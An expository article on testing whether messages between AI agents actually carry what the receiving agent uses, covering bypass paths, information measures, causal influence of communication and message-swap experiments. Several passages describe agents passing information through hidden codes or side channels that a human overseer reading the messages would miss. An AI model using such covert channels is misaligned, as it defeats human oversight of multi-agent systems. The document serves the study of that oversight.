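# Testing whether messages between AI agents carry the information the receiving agent uses

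## What it means for a message to carry what the next agent uses

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop, with tools that let it open files, search the web or take other actions. Many systems now divide a task among several agents. One agent might summarize a long contract, and another might use the summary to fill in a payment form. Each agent works from its own context, which is the text its model receives as input when producing its next words. The summary should therefore be the second agent's only source of information about the contract.

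Anyone who oversees such a system would like to learn what passed between the two agents from the one-page summary, because reading everything both agents saw and wrote takes far longer. A readable summary doesn't guarantee this, because the second agent may ignore it, have the same facts from somewhere else, or pick up something in the wording that no human reader would notice.

### The causal diagram

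The sender is the agent that writes the message, and the receiver is the agent that later reads it and acts. The sender has a private context, X, which the receiver should not see except through the message. Both agents may also read or be affected by shared inputs, W, such as a prompt, file, tool or feedback signal. The sender writes a message, M, and the receiver takes an action, A, such as giving an answer, making a choice or sending a command to a tool.

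In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. In the intended design, arrows run from the private context X and from W to the message M, because the sender uses both to write it. Arrows also run from M and W to the action A. No arrow runs from X to A or W, so every path from the private context to the action goes through the message.

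A bypass is any other path. If the sender saves its notes in a folder that the receiver later opens, X affects W and W affects A. If a software fault pastes a page of the contract into the receiver's prompt, X affects A directly. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) require that their experiments have no such paths. When they replace a message, it has to be the only path between the agents that changes. They study latent messages, which are made of a model's internal numerical states rather than words, but the same condition applies to text.

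For a single model that reasons in writing before it answers, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, draw arrows from the prompt to the reasoning and from both to the output. Because of the direct arrow from prompt to output, the reasoning can look sensible while the answer comes from something in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. Giving the reasoning and the answering to two agents with separate contexts is a way to remove that arrow.

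### Why designers keep contexts apart

Many designers separate contexts for a more mundane reason, which is to keep them from filling up with unneeded detail. In *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system of personal agents, a coordinating agent instructs subagents in ordinary language and each subagent works in its own context, so the details of every subtask stay out of the coordinator's context. *CORPGEN* (2026) has a research agent that browses the web and returns only a structured report, for much the same reason. Some designs also separate contexts for security. A system that reads private mail, browses arbitrary web pages and sends messages is vulnerable to anyone who can plant instructions on a web page. The essay *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* proposes giving these functions to different agents. One agent summarises the private data, and another, the only one that can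 send anything out, receives only approved content.

Messages that carry what the next agent uses help oversight only if people can read them. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, lists many advantages of sending internal vectors between agents, but it describes natural language as having a decisive advantage for debugging, auditing and safety review because people can read it immediately. Even with readable messages, oversight isn't easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and deliberation end up spread over many contexts, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning.

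Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, found some evidence that separating contexts makes the text itself more faithful to the model's reasoning. They had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each in a fresh context, and then combine the answers. When they added a biasing feature to the input, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 points for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the same subquestion format in one continuous context, accuracy fell by 16.0 points, so the smaller drop seems to come from the separate contexts rather than the format. Without the bias, however, the method was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning (81.8% compared with 86.0%). The separation was also incomplete, because the model saw the original question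 again when it combined the answers.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to answer from its written reasoning alone, with the question removed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 57.1%, while a version that could still see the question scored 63.3%. The restricted version scored slightly higher on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 79.9% to 78.6%, but thirteen points lower on the broad knowledge test MMLU. A model can therefore work without direct access to the question, but the effect on its accuracy depends a good deal on the task.

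However, agents with separate roles, such as a "planner" and an "executor", may well share a conversation history. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about earlier multi-agent systems. Its own design runs each role as an isolated call with no shared history and passes on only selected symbolic outputs.

### The colour and the size

Suppose a file describes an object by its colour, red or blue, and its size, large or small. The four combinations are equally likely. The sender opens the file and writes a one-word message, "red" or "blue". The receiver chooses from four boxes, one for each combination, and is right if it picks the box that matches the file.

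With no information, the receiver picks the right box 25% of the time. The message lets it rule out two boxes. The remaining two are equally likely, so without a bypass, no rule for choosing between them (always the large one, always the small one, a coin toss) is right more than 50% of the time. If the receiver picks the right box in 90 runs out of 100, the size reached it through a bypass.

A leak can also have a smaller effect on the score. If the size reaches the receiver in a fraction b of runs, and the receiver always uses it when it has it, the expected score is 50% + b × 50%. A bypass that works one time in ten therefore gives an expected score of 55%, but a receiver with no bypass will score 55 or more out of 100 by luck nearly one time in five. A score of exactly 50% doesn't show that the design is sound either, because the receiver may have had the size and not used it, or it may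 have got the colour from the file as well and never needed the message.

Information theory gives a way to count what gets through. The entropy of X measures how uncertain one is about X before learning anything, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. For the file there are four values with probability ¼, and the entropy is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. After the message one question remains, the size. The average uncertainty that remains once M is known is the conditional entropy, H(X | M), here 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference:

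I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so that learning one is no help at all in guessing the other.

The same calculation works for the action. A receiver that uses the colour but always guesses "large" makes a choice that shares 1 bit with the file, and one that is always right makes a choice that shares 2. If the shared inputs are the same in every run and the file affects the action only through the message, then I(X; A) cannot exceed I(X; M), because processing a message cannot add information about the file. So if the action shares 2 bits with the file and the message shares only 1, something else carried the second bit. Conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X gives about A when M is already known, measures that surplus directly. Shared inputs that vary from run to run would spoil the comparison, because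 they can act as a key for decoding the message. If both agents see the same coin toss, and the sender swaps the two colour words whenever the coin lands heads, the message alone shares 0 bits with the file, yet the receiver can work out the colour.

Mutual information does not measure meaning. Suppose the sender writes "blue" whenever the object is red and "red" whenever it is blue, and the receiver has learned to expect this. The message still shares exactly 1 bit with the file and the receiver still scores 50%, but a human reader who takes the words literally gets the colour wrong every time.

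### Four claims about one message

When someone says that a message carries what the next agent uses, they could mean any of the following:

1. The message contains the information.
2. The receiver acts on it.
3. No other route carries the sender's information to the receiver.
4. A human reader gets from the message what the receiver gets.

People often slide from one of these to another, and each can fail while others hold.

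If a receiver always picks the large red box, the sender's message can contain 1 bit about the file without affecting the receiver's choice. Researchers who study artificial agents that invent their own signals have long worried about this problem. They distinguish positive signalling (the message depends on the sender's situation) from positive listening (the receiver's behaviour depends on the message). In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out that a receiver could ignore the messages no matter how informative they are.

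Language models often act on messages from other models. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions separately, then let one of them, the receiver, revise its answer after a message from another. One of the models was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they tested on medical exam questions. In cases where the receiver had started out wrong and the sender right, a message with only the sender's answer always contained the correct answer. The receiver ended up correct in 38.79% of these cases, compared with 6.90% when it revised with no message and 80.17% when it saw the sender's full reasoning. But acting on a message can also make the receiver's answer worse. When the receiver had started out right and the sender wrong, the receiver stayed correct in 98.28% of cases with no message, but in only 42.24% with the sender's full reasoning.

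Reading the message cannot establish that the receiver has no other route to the information, because that depends on what else the receiver can access. If the receiver can open the file, it may be right every time without using the message, even if the message is accurate and readable. The other route can also be something nobody thought of as a channel. Lazaridou and Baroni report cases in which agents learned to exchange information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they wrote in those turns.

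A human reader can learn less from a message than the receiver does, even when the message is the receiver's only source of information. Suppose the sender writes a whole sentence instead of one word, choosing "The object is red" when the object is large and "It is a red object" when it is small. A receiver that has learned this pattern picks the right box every time. This is leakage, because the receiver gets more than the message openly states, but it isn't a bypass, because the size travels inside the message. The overseer sees the same 100% score in both cases.

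Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measure this with the steganographic gap in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. The gap is how much the message improves the receiver's decisions minus how much it improves those of a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. In the example, the message raises the receiver from 25% to 100% and the trusted agent from 25% to 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points.

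A message can convey more than its plain meaning without a deliberate code. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents, trained together on top of an ordinary language model, that took "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, in a context where no person would infer the colour. Narrowing the channel doesn't force agents to use plain language either. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which asks how much computation a model can do between points where people can read it, observes that a tightly restricted channel creates an incentive to pack as much entropy as possible into each token, the unit of text that a model handles. Viteri and colleagues concede that their model could in principle hide the question in an unnatural code. As evidence against this, they note that its reasoning also helped GPT-2, a much older model too weak to decode anything sophisticated. That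 result is reassuring about elaborate codes, but less so about small shifts in what ordinary words convey, as in the yellow hat example.

A message channel is a binding bottleneck if the receiver acts on the messages and has no other route to the sender's private context. Any of that context the receiver uses must then be in the messages, which is containment. The messages may still not be readable to an overseer. An overseer who wants to rely on reading them therefore needs both a binding bottleneck and the ability to get from the text what the receiver gets.

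### Fresh secrets

The 50% ceiling holds because the receiver cannot guess the size, but in real work it often could. Suppose the files come from a public catalogue in which nearly every red object is large. A receiver that learned this in training will read "red", pick the large red box and be right nearly every time, without any bypass. Its choice correlates with the size in the file only because both reflect the same catalogue. An overseer would be wrong to take the high score as proof of a hidden route or as proof that the message conveyed the size.

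The remedy is a fresh secret, a value drawn at random at test time and shown only to the sender, so that the receiver cannot know it from training or work it out. In the example, a program tosses two coins when the test starts to set the colour and size, writes them into the file, and gives the file only to the sender. In the diagram, no arrow now enters X from anything else in the system. If the receiver's choices then track the size, some path must lead from the file to the choice, because no common cause remains to explain the match.

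Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a test of this kind on a system whose agents pass on internal states instead of text. The sender and receiver were both instances of Qwen3-8B. For each case, a program made up four names and paired each with a signal word, using seven-letter strings for both. The sender saw the pairs. The receiver saw only a question that gave one signal word and asked which of the four names went with it. With the sender's real states, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had instead processed pairs that could not answer the question, the receiver got 126, 122 and 117 out of 500, about what guessing would give. These low scores show that the receiver had no other way to find the answer.

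The argument works only if the test doesn't leak the fresh secret to the receiver. If the program that generates the secret also writes it to a log the receiver can open, or builds the receiver's prompt from the same random seed, the test creates its own bypass. Random strings are also artificial content, and a receiver that cannot access a made-up signal word may still have access to other things in the sender's context, such as how long the sender took or which tool it used last.

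## Information in a message versus influence on the receiver

The distinction between positive signalling and positive listening is older than teams of language models. It comes from research in which small neural networks invented their own signals while learning to play games together. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating the ones that earned reward. To show that the agents were communicating, most researchers reported a higher reward with a message channel than without, or a chart of which message went with which situation. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reviewed the measures then in use and found that most concerned only the sender.

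Lowe and colleagues define an agent as showing positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message changes its behaviour compared with an empty message. A log of messages and actions is enough to look for positive signalling, but positive listening is harder to establish because it depends on what the receiver would have done if it had received a different message. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that both definitions are loose and that most agents with a channel satisfy them to some degree, so in practice the question is how much an agent signals or listens.

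It seems natural that agents would only learn to signal if another agent was listening. Their main experiment shows that this is wrong.

### Signals that no agent used

Two agents played a matrix game in which each picked one of two actions at the same moment. Each agent had a table giving its reward for each of the four combinations, and both agents saw both tables. Before acting, they took turns sending one of four symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Sending a symbol didn't reduce an agent's reward. Larger versions had four actions and six symbols, or eight actions and ten symbols. Because both agents already knew the rewards, a message could add little beyond a hint of the sender's next move.

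When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents settled on fixed actions, or cycled through them in competitive games, and didn't learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new random rewards for every round, which made the other agent harder to predict, and a pattern appeared in the messages. They measured it with speaker consistency, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the version that Lowe and colleagues used, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and that same agent's next action a:

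SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The published figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With two actions, the maximum is 0.69 nats. Messages picked at random score about 0.001, and the trained agents scored 0.202. A chart of one pair's behaviour showed an agent plainly announcing its next move.

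The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The symbol an agent sent could therefore not affect the other agent, yet speaker consistency hardly changed.

| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver sees random replacements | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
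| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The rewards were the same too. In the smallest game the agents earned 1.43 per round with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The last two rows of the table point to the cause. Each agent was a single network whose hidden layers fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. For the agent to act well, its hidden layers have to separate situations that call for one action from those that call for the other. The message output uses the same layers, so it tends to give the two groups different symbols even if its own weights are random. That is why an untrained message output still scored 0.171. When the researchers gave each agent one network for messages and another for actions, the link between the two nearly vanished. They write that it disappeared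 completely, which slightly overstates the result for the middle game, where 0.124 remained. The pattern was the same when agents remembered the last five rounds, with 0.169 for normal training, 0.195 for scrambled messages and 0.016 for separate networks.

The agents also had little reason to use the messages. The researchers trained further networks to predict an agent's action from what its opponent could see. Leaving out the message barely lowered the networks' accuracy, because the reward tables already provided most of the same information.

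This is one simple family of games, and Lowe and colleagues don't claim that the failure is common, but they expect it could occur wherever messages and actions come from shared layers. That includes language-model agents, since the same network generates an agent's messages and its tool commands. If an agent announces a plan and then carries it out, the match is weak evidence that the announcement influenced any other agent.

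### Correlating messages with the receiver's actions

An obvious fix is to keep the formula but replace the sender's action with the other agent's. Jaques and colleagues call this instantaneous coordination. It concerns the right agent, but an example from Lowe and colleagues shows that it can miss cases where that agent does respond to the message.

Suppose the sender always announces truthfully which of its two actions it will take, the receiver always picks the best reply, and the reward table is drawn at random each round. After either announcement, the receiver's best reply is its own action 1 in half of the rounds and action 2 in the other half. Over many rounds, each message is followed by each reply equally often, so instantaneous coordination is zero. Yet the receiver depends heavily on the message, because the best replies to the two announcements differ in half of the rounds, and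 in those rounds the receiver's choice depends on which message it gets. The pooled counts hide this dependence because under some tables the receiver answers "action 1" with its action 1 and "action 2" with its action 2, while under others it does the reverse.

The measure can also give a positive score when the receiver ignores the message. Lowe and colleagues list a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but this holds only if no shared input influences both agents. In the coloured-box example, suppose a common prompt already states the colour. The sender writes "red", the receiver picks a red box without reading the message, and the message matches the choice every time. Only changing the message would show that it had no effect.

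### Causal influence of communication

The measure that Lowe and colleagues propose instead, causal influence of communication (CIC), works by changing the message. The calculation for one game goes as follows:

1. Hold fixed everything else that the receiver sees.
2. Deliver each possible message m in turn and record the receiver's probability of each action, p(a | m).
3. Average these over the messages, each weighted by its probability p(m), to get p(a), the receiver's behaviour when the message is unknown.
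4. Measure how far the behaviour under each message departs from that average:

CIC = Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

The tester then averages the result over many games. The formula again computes mutual information, but the probabilities describe one situation at a time, so opposite effects in different situations can't cancel each other out.

Suppose a receiver always guesses "large" and follows the colour in the message 90% of the time. If the two messages are equally likely, it picks each of the two large boxes half the time. After "red", it picks the large red box with probability 0.9 and the large blue one with probability 0.1. Its CIC is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. A receiver that always followed the colour would score 1 bit, and one that ignored the message would score 0. In the truthful-announcement example, with the two messages weighted equally,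 the receiver scores 1 bit in half of the rounds and 0 in the others. Its average CIC is therefore 0.5 bits, whereas its instantaneous coordination was 0.

The published algorithm weights each message by p(m), its probability under the sender's own policy in that game. If the sender always writes the same message in a given situation, that message gets all the weight and the formula gives zero, even if the receiver would have obeyed any other message. Giving every message equal weight avoids this.

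By the formula, a receiver that ignores its messages scores 0, but the lowest values in the paper are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols, so the computation seems to have added a constant that depends only on the size of the symbol set. The relevant quantity is therefore how far each published score is above that constant.

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
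|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (nats) | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Average CIC (nats) | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Games within 2% of the floor | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

In the vast majority of games, changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver. The result is less clear for the smallest game, where average influence is 0.022 nats above the floor. If nearly all of that excess came from the 10.7% of games outside the 2% band, influence in those games averaged about 0.2 nats, close to a third of the maximum. A minority of messages may have had a real effect, although the scrambling experiment suggests that it didn't increase the agents' rewards.

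Lowe and colleagues also describe checking the weights that lead from the message into the receiver's network. If all of them are zero, the message can't affect the receiver. Nonzero weights don't prove that it does, and in their games the message weights were about as large as those for the reward tables, which the agents did use. This check doesn't work for language models that exchange text, because a message enters through the same weights as the rest of the prompt.

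A high CIC doesn't rule out a bypass. A receiver that takes the colour from the message and the size from the sender's file has a CIC of 1 bit, the same as a receiver with no access to the file.

### Influence as a reward

Jaques and colleagues arrived at nearly the same quantity independently, and used it to train agents as well as to study them. Their influence reward scores a single message:

c = D_KL [ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ]

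D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The calculation is counterfactual because it measures how the receiver's probabilities in this exact situation would have differed if the sender had sent something else. The situation s has to include the receiver's memory as well as its current view, because earlier events in that memory may have shaped both the message and the action.

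The reward, averaged over many messages, equals the mutual information between message and action in that situation. Scores for single messages can differ widely. If a sender writes "red" nine times out of ten and "blue" otherwise, and the receiver always acts on the colour, each "red" scores 0.15 bits and each "blue" scores 3.3 bits, because "blue" moves the receiver much further from its usual behaviour.

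The experiments used two games in which five agents gather apples. In *Cleanup*, some agents have to clean a river before apples will grow, and in *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. Agents whose message output earned the influence reward reached a collective score of 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, while standard agents reached 89 and 485. The best setting in *Cleanup* rewarded the message output only for influence, with no reward from the game.

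An agent's influence came in short bursts, exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers restricted the analysis to moments of at least average influence. Average influence over a long run can therefore be low even if a few messages strongly affected the receiver.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should reflect useful information, because the receiver is rewarded only by the game and can ignore messages that don't help. As evidence, they report that agents that were influenced more by messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. They add that this may depend on repeated play, in which a sender that misleads others loses its influence. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019)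 rewarded receivers directly for reacting to messages, but they warn that most ways of reacting hurt performance. They intended the reward only to get agents to start using the channel.

In another experiment by Jaques and colleagues, the agents had no message channel but still communicated. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple changed its plans when it saw the first agent move. In a system whose agents should communicate only by message, this would bypass the message channel. The tester can measure this influence with the same formula, using the sender's movements in place of its messages, but only if they think to vary the movements.

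### How much listening counts

All of these calculations concern the receiver's next action, but a message may take effect much later. Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover every message the receiver has received so far. They trained a second predictor that sees the receiver's history with the messages removed, and compared its predictions with what the receiver does. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, expresses the result as a difference of entropies, the uncertainty about the action without the messages minus the uncertainty with them.

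The definition of positive listening is also easy to satisfy. Suppose a receiver picks a box at random when no message comes and picks the large red box whenever any message comes. It meets the 2019 definition because it behaves differently when it gets a message, even though it responds to "red" and "blue" in the same way. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, call positive listening a relatively weak requirement and add a degree of sensitivity. A receiver listens with sensitivity s if its response to the message it got differs from its response to at least s other messages. They count silence as a message, so the receiver that reacts only to the arrival of a message has sensitivity 1, and one that also distinguishes "red" from "blue" has sensitivity 2. Sensitivity does not measure how large or useful the differences are.

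The 2026 audits apply these distinctions to language models. Zhang and Emu test for positive signalling by checking whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer was correct. They use "positive listening" for the presence effect, the change between the right message and none, and "CIC" for the content effect, which compares the right message with a swapped message, which the same sender wrote for a different case. Their CIC is a different calculation from the 2019 one. It compares realistic messages with each other, since nobody can try every possible text.

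*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had language-model agents send each other numbers while playing strategic games, and separately tested whether the receivers' decisions depended on those numbers. Under two ways of producing the numbers, it found a significant association in 21 of 60 and 23 of 57 combinations of model, game and assigned personality. A further comparison found an association in 28 of 117 cases for numbers that agents had written and 3 of 53 for injected noise, the latter being about what chance would give. The noise result shows that receivers don't react to just any number. However, a number chosen by an agent, unlike random noise, can reflect the state of the game, which may also affect the receiver's decision. Unless the test holds that state fixed, some of the associations could arise even if receivers ignored the numbers.

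A receiver can also act on a message but draw the wrong conclusion from it. CIC would give a high score to a receiver that reliably misreads its messages, because the messages still change what it does. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tests whether the message format can hold the information that a joint decision needs, whether the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and whether the receiver uses it correctly. Its tasks have exactly known correct probabilities, so an error in the final answer can be traced to the format, the sender or the receiver.

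## Deleting, swapping and altering messages

The 2019 calculation of causal influence requires delivering every possible message to the receiver in turn. This is practical with four symbols but not with sentences, so a tester working with language models has to pick a few replacements. The choice matters because each replacement takes something different away from the receiver.

Suppose the sender in the coloured-box example writes "I opened file 12. The object is red." The tester can intercept this message and deliver any of the following instead.

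| Replacement | What the receiver gets | What it keeps of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zeros or noise | "qx7 vv0 lmp 3kk" | At most the length |
| Neutral placebo | "I opened file 12. The work is complete." | Length, format and apparent sender |
| Swapped message | "I opened file 31. The object is blue." | The form of a real report by the same sender |
| Self-written message | The receiver's own notes on the task | The extra computation, and whatever the receiver can work out alone |
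| One fact changed | "I opened file 12. The object is blue." | Everything except the colour |

The presence effect compares the right message with no message, and the content effect compares it with a swapped one.

### Freezing the sender's work

These comparisons are informative only if nothing but the message differs. Testers usually run the sender once for each case and save its message. They then start several copies of the receiver from the same context, give each copy a different version of the message, and compare the copies' actions case by case.

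If the tester reran the sender for every condition, the sender would often word its message differently or even reach another conclusion, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The tester then couldn't separate the effect of removing a message from the effect of a bad run by the sender. The problem is worse in conversations, because a change in the receiver's reply alters what the sender writes next.

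In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li and colleagues also freeze the receiver's first attempt, so every condition starts from the same solution. The receiver can revise it even when no message arrives. On the medical exam questions, 69.33% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were correct. Estimated accuracy rose to 70.28% after a revision with no message and to 70.89% after a revision with the sender's full reasoning. More than half of the apparent gain from communication therefore came from the chance to revise.

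Freezing the sender doesn't remove the randomness in the receiver. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), a study of rule-breaking in teams of agents, compared three runs of each of 192 unchanged prompts. For 14 of the prompts (7.3%), the receiver didn't choose the same action every time. A tester who finds that a new message changed a few actions has to compare that number with how many actions change when the same prompt is rerun.

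Zhang and Emu also check their test procedure. If they mask the message completely, delivering a different message must not change the result. If they put the right message in the slot for the swapped one, the content effect must be exactly zero. Something besides the message differs between the runs if either check fails.

### What deletion and noise can break

Deleting a message removes its content, but also a cue to act and text that the receiver's instructions may tell it to expect. A receiver that picks the large red box regardless of the message's content might stop and ask for its missing input when no message arrives. The presence effect would then be large even though the receiver never used the content.

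Noise, by contrast, is something the receiver would never encounter in normal work. Random characters, or random numbers in place of internal states, can disrupt a model's processing in ways unrelated to the missing content. Zhang and Emu therefore use noise, scrambling and shuffling only as diagnostics. They also measure how closely each replacement resembles real messages and how unstable it makes the receiver.

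Even ordinary text can change a receiver's answers without giving it useful information. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had receivers answer multiple-choice questions again, with either each answer option moved along by one position or a message written for another question added. Neither change was informative, but some wrong answers became right. The researchers then calculated the score a receiver would get if the best available answer to each question were picked with hindsight. Real messages raise this score well above the receiver's own, which makes them look useful. But when the researchers matched the number of changed answers, the uninformative changes reproduced a median of 76% of the rise. Counting the questions that a receiver got right only with a message therefore overstates how much messages help, because almost any disturbance would correct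 some answers.

### Splitting the presence effect

A swapped message helps because it is a real message, with the usual length, style and format, but about the wrong case. Let U be the receiver's average score over a fixed set of cases, with a subscript for the message it got. The presence effect is U_right − U_none. Subtracting U_swapped and adding it back changes nothing:

U_right − U_none = (U_swapped − U_none) + (U_right − U_swapped)

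The presence effect therefore equals the effect of a swapped message plus the content effect. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any receiver and any score, as long as all three averages cover the same cases.

In the box example, a receiver that follows the colour and guesses the size scores 25% with no message and 50% with the right one. If the tester picks swapped messages at random, they give the right colour half of the time and the receiver scores 25%. The presence effect of 25 points therefore splits into 0 points from receiving any message and 25 from receiving the right one. A receiver that refuses to choose without a message, but picks the large red box whenever it gets one, scores 0% with no message and 25% with either the right message or a swapped one. Its presence effect is also 25 points, but all 25 come from receiving any message.

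The split also depends on how the tester picks the swapped messages. If these messages always name the wrong colour, the first receiver scores 0% with them and its split becomes −25 + 50. The receiver and the right message are the same as before, but the content effect has doubled because half of it now measures the harm done by wrong information.

A swapped message can also resemble the right one too closely. In *LatBridge*, where agents exchange internal states, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced messages with ones from another problem in the same branch of mathematics or another simulated household task of the same type, matching their length and numerical scale. For receivers based on Qwen models, accuracy fell from 22.7% to 0.4% in mathematics and from 30.4% to 7.5% on the household tasks. Tasks of the same type probably share some actions, and a swap within the type preserves that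 information, which may explain part of the remaining 7.5%. Zhu and colleagues note that a complete swap and no message can give different results.

### Two effects that nearly cancel

Zhang and Emu applied the split to a system in which the sender relays its internal states to the receiver. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.00 percentage point, which looks like a channel that does almost nothing. But a swapped message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right message was 5.17 points better than a swapped one:

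−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

The 95% confidence intervals of both parts exclude zero, so the receiver did respond to whether the message concerned its own problem. The overall effect is small only because the two parts nearly cancel. The −6.17 could arise because a message about another problem misleads the receiver, or because injected states disrupt it regardless of their content.

The table gives all six of their results, in percentage points. MATH-500 consists of competition-level mathematics problems.

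| Model and benchmark | Problems × runs | Presence effect | Effect of a swapped message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
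| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In every run, the receiver answered each problem once with the right message, once with no message, and four times with different swapped messages. The researchers averaged the scores from the four swaps. The samples are still small. The −1.00 in the first row is a net loss of three answers out of 300, and the +10.00 in the last row is a difference of four problems out of 40. All the ARC-Challenge intervals include zero, as does the content-effect interval in the last row. The content-effect interval for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

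Messages raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points, and over half of that gain remained when the message was about another problem. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from receiving a message of this kind at all, perhaps because of the additional computation. Without the swap, readers would probably have attributed the gain to information from the sender.

Zhang and Emu also measured how much each message changed the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its output. The size of this change predicted the score poorly. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed large changes without an overall gain, while accuracy on MATH-500 improved even in runs with small changes. An overseer interested in the receiver's final action therefore has to measure the message's effect on that action.

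### Messages the receiver writes for itself

A positive content effect shows that a message about the current problem is more useful than a message about a different problem. But the receiver might have written an equally good message itself. Zhang and Emu tested this by having the receiver write its own message through the same interface, with the same amount of computation.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, but the interval for the difference included zero. The test therefore found no advantage in having a separate sender, even though the content effect was over five points. The result doesn't show that the advantage is negligible, because none of the intervals lay inside the one-point margin that Zhang and Emu had set for testing equivalence.

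Qwen3-8B showed the reverse on MATH-500. Its content effect was only 1.88 points, but it scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with the self-written one, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. It also scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with no message. The self-written message therefore did not improve the score, while a message about an unrelated problem raised it by about eight points. This odd pattern may be due to chance, since the test used forty problems and a single run.

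Messages the receiver writes for itself can also reveal a bypass when the sender holds a fresh secret. If the secret appears in these notes more often than it would by chance, it reached the receiver by a route other than the sender's messages.

### Split evidence and changed facts

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the evidence between two agents, so that the sender had evidence the receiver lacked. Diffusion language models write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text instead of adding one word at a time. The agents sent each other short lists of numbers computed from their internal states. The researchers trained small adapters to write and read these lists, and left the models unchanged.

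Their main test used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, in which two facts together support each answer. Each agent got one of the facts, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and both agents saw the question and the options. Over 1,000 questions, the receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with swapped ones. In terms of the identity:

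+8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0

The receiver did far worse with a swapped message than with no message, so the right messages did not help merely by giving it something extra to read. The 34-point gap between right and swapped messages does not measure how much the sender's facts contributed, because the right messages added only 8.2 points and the other 25.8 are damage from the wrong ones. The researchers took every swapped message from a question with a different correct option. They had also trained the messages to preserve the label of the correct answer, so a swapped message may have steered the receiver towards a wrong option.

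The presence effect also depended on timing. The figures above come from agents that exchanged messages four times while working. When the agents worked separately and exchanged messages once, just before the receiver's decision, the receiver was right 87.8% of the time and the presence effect was 15.2 points.
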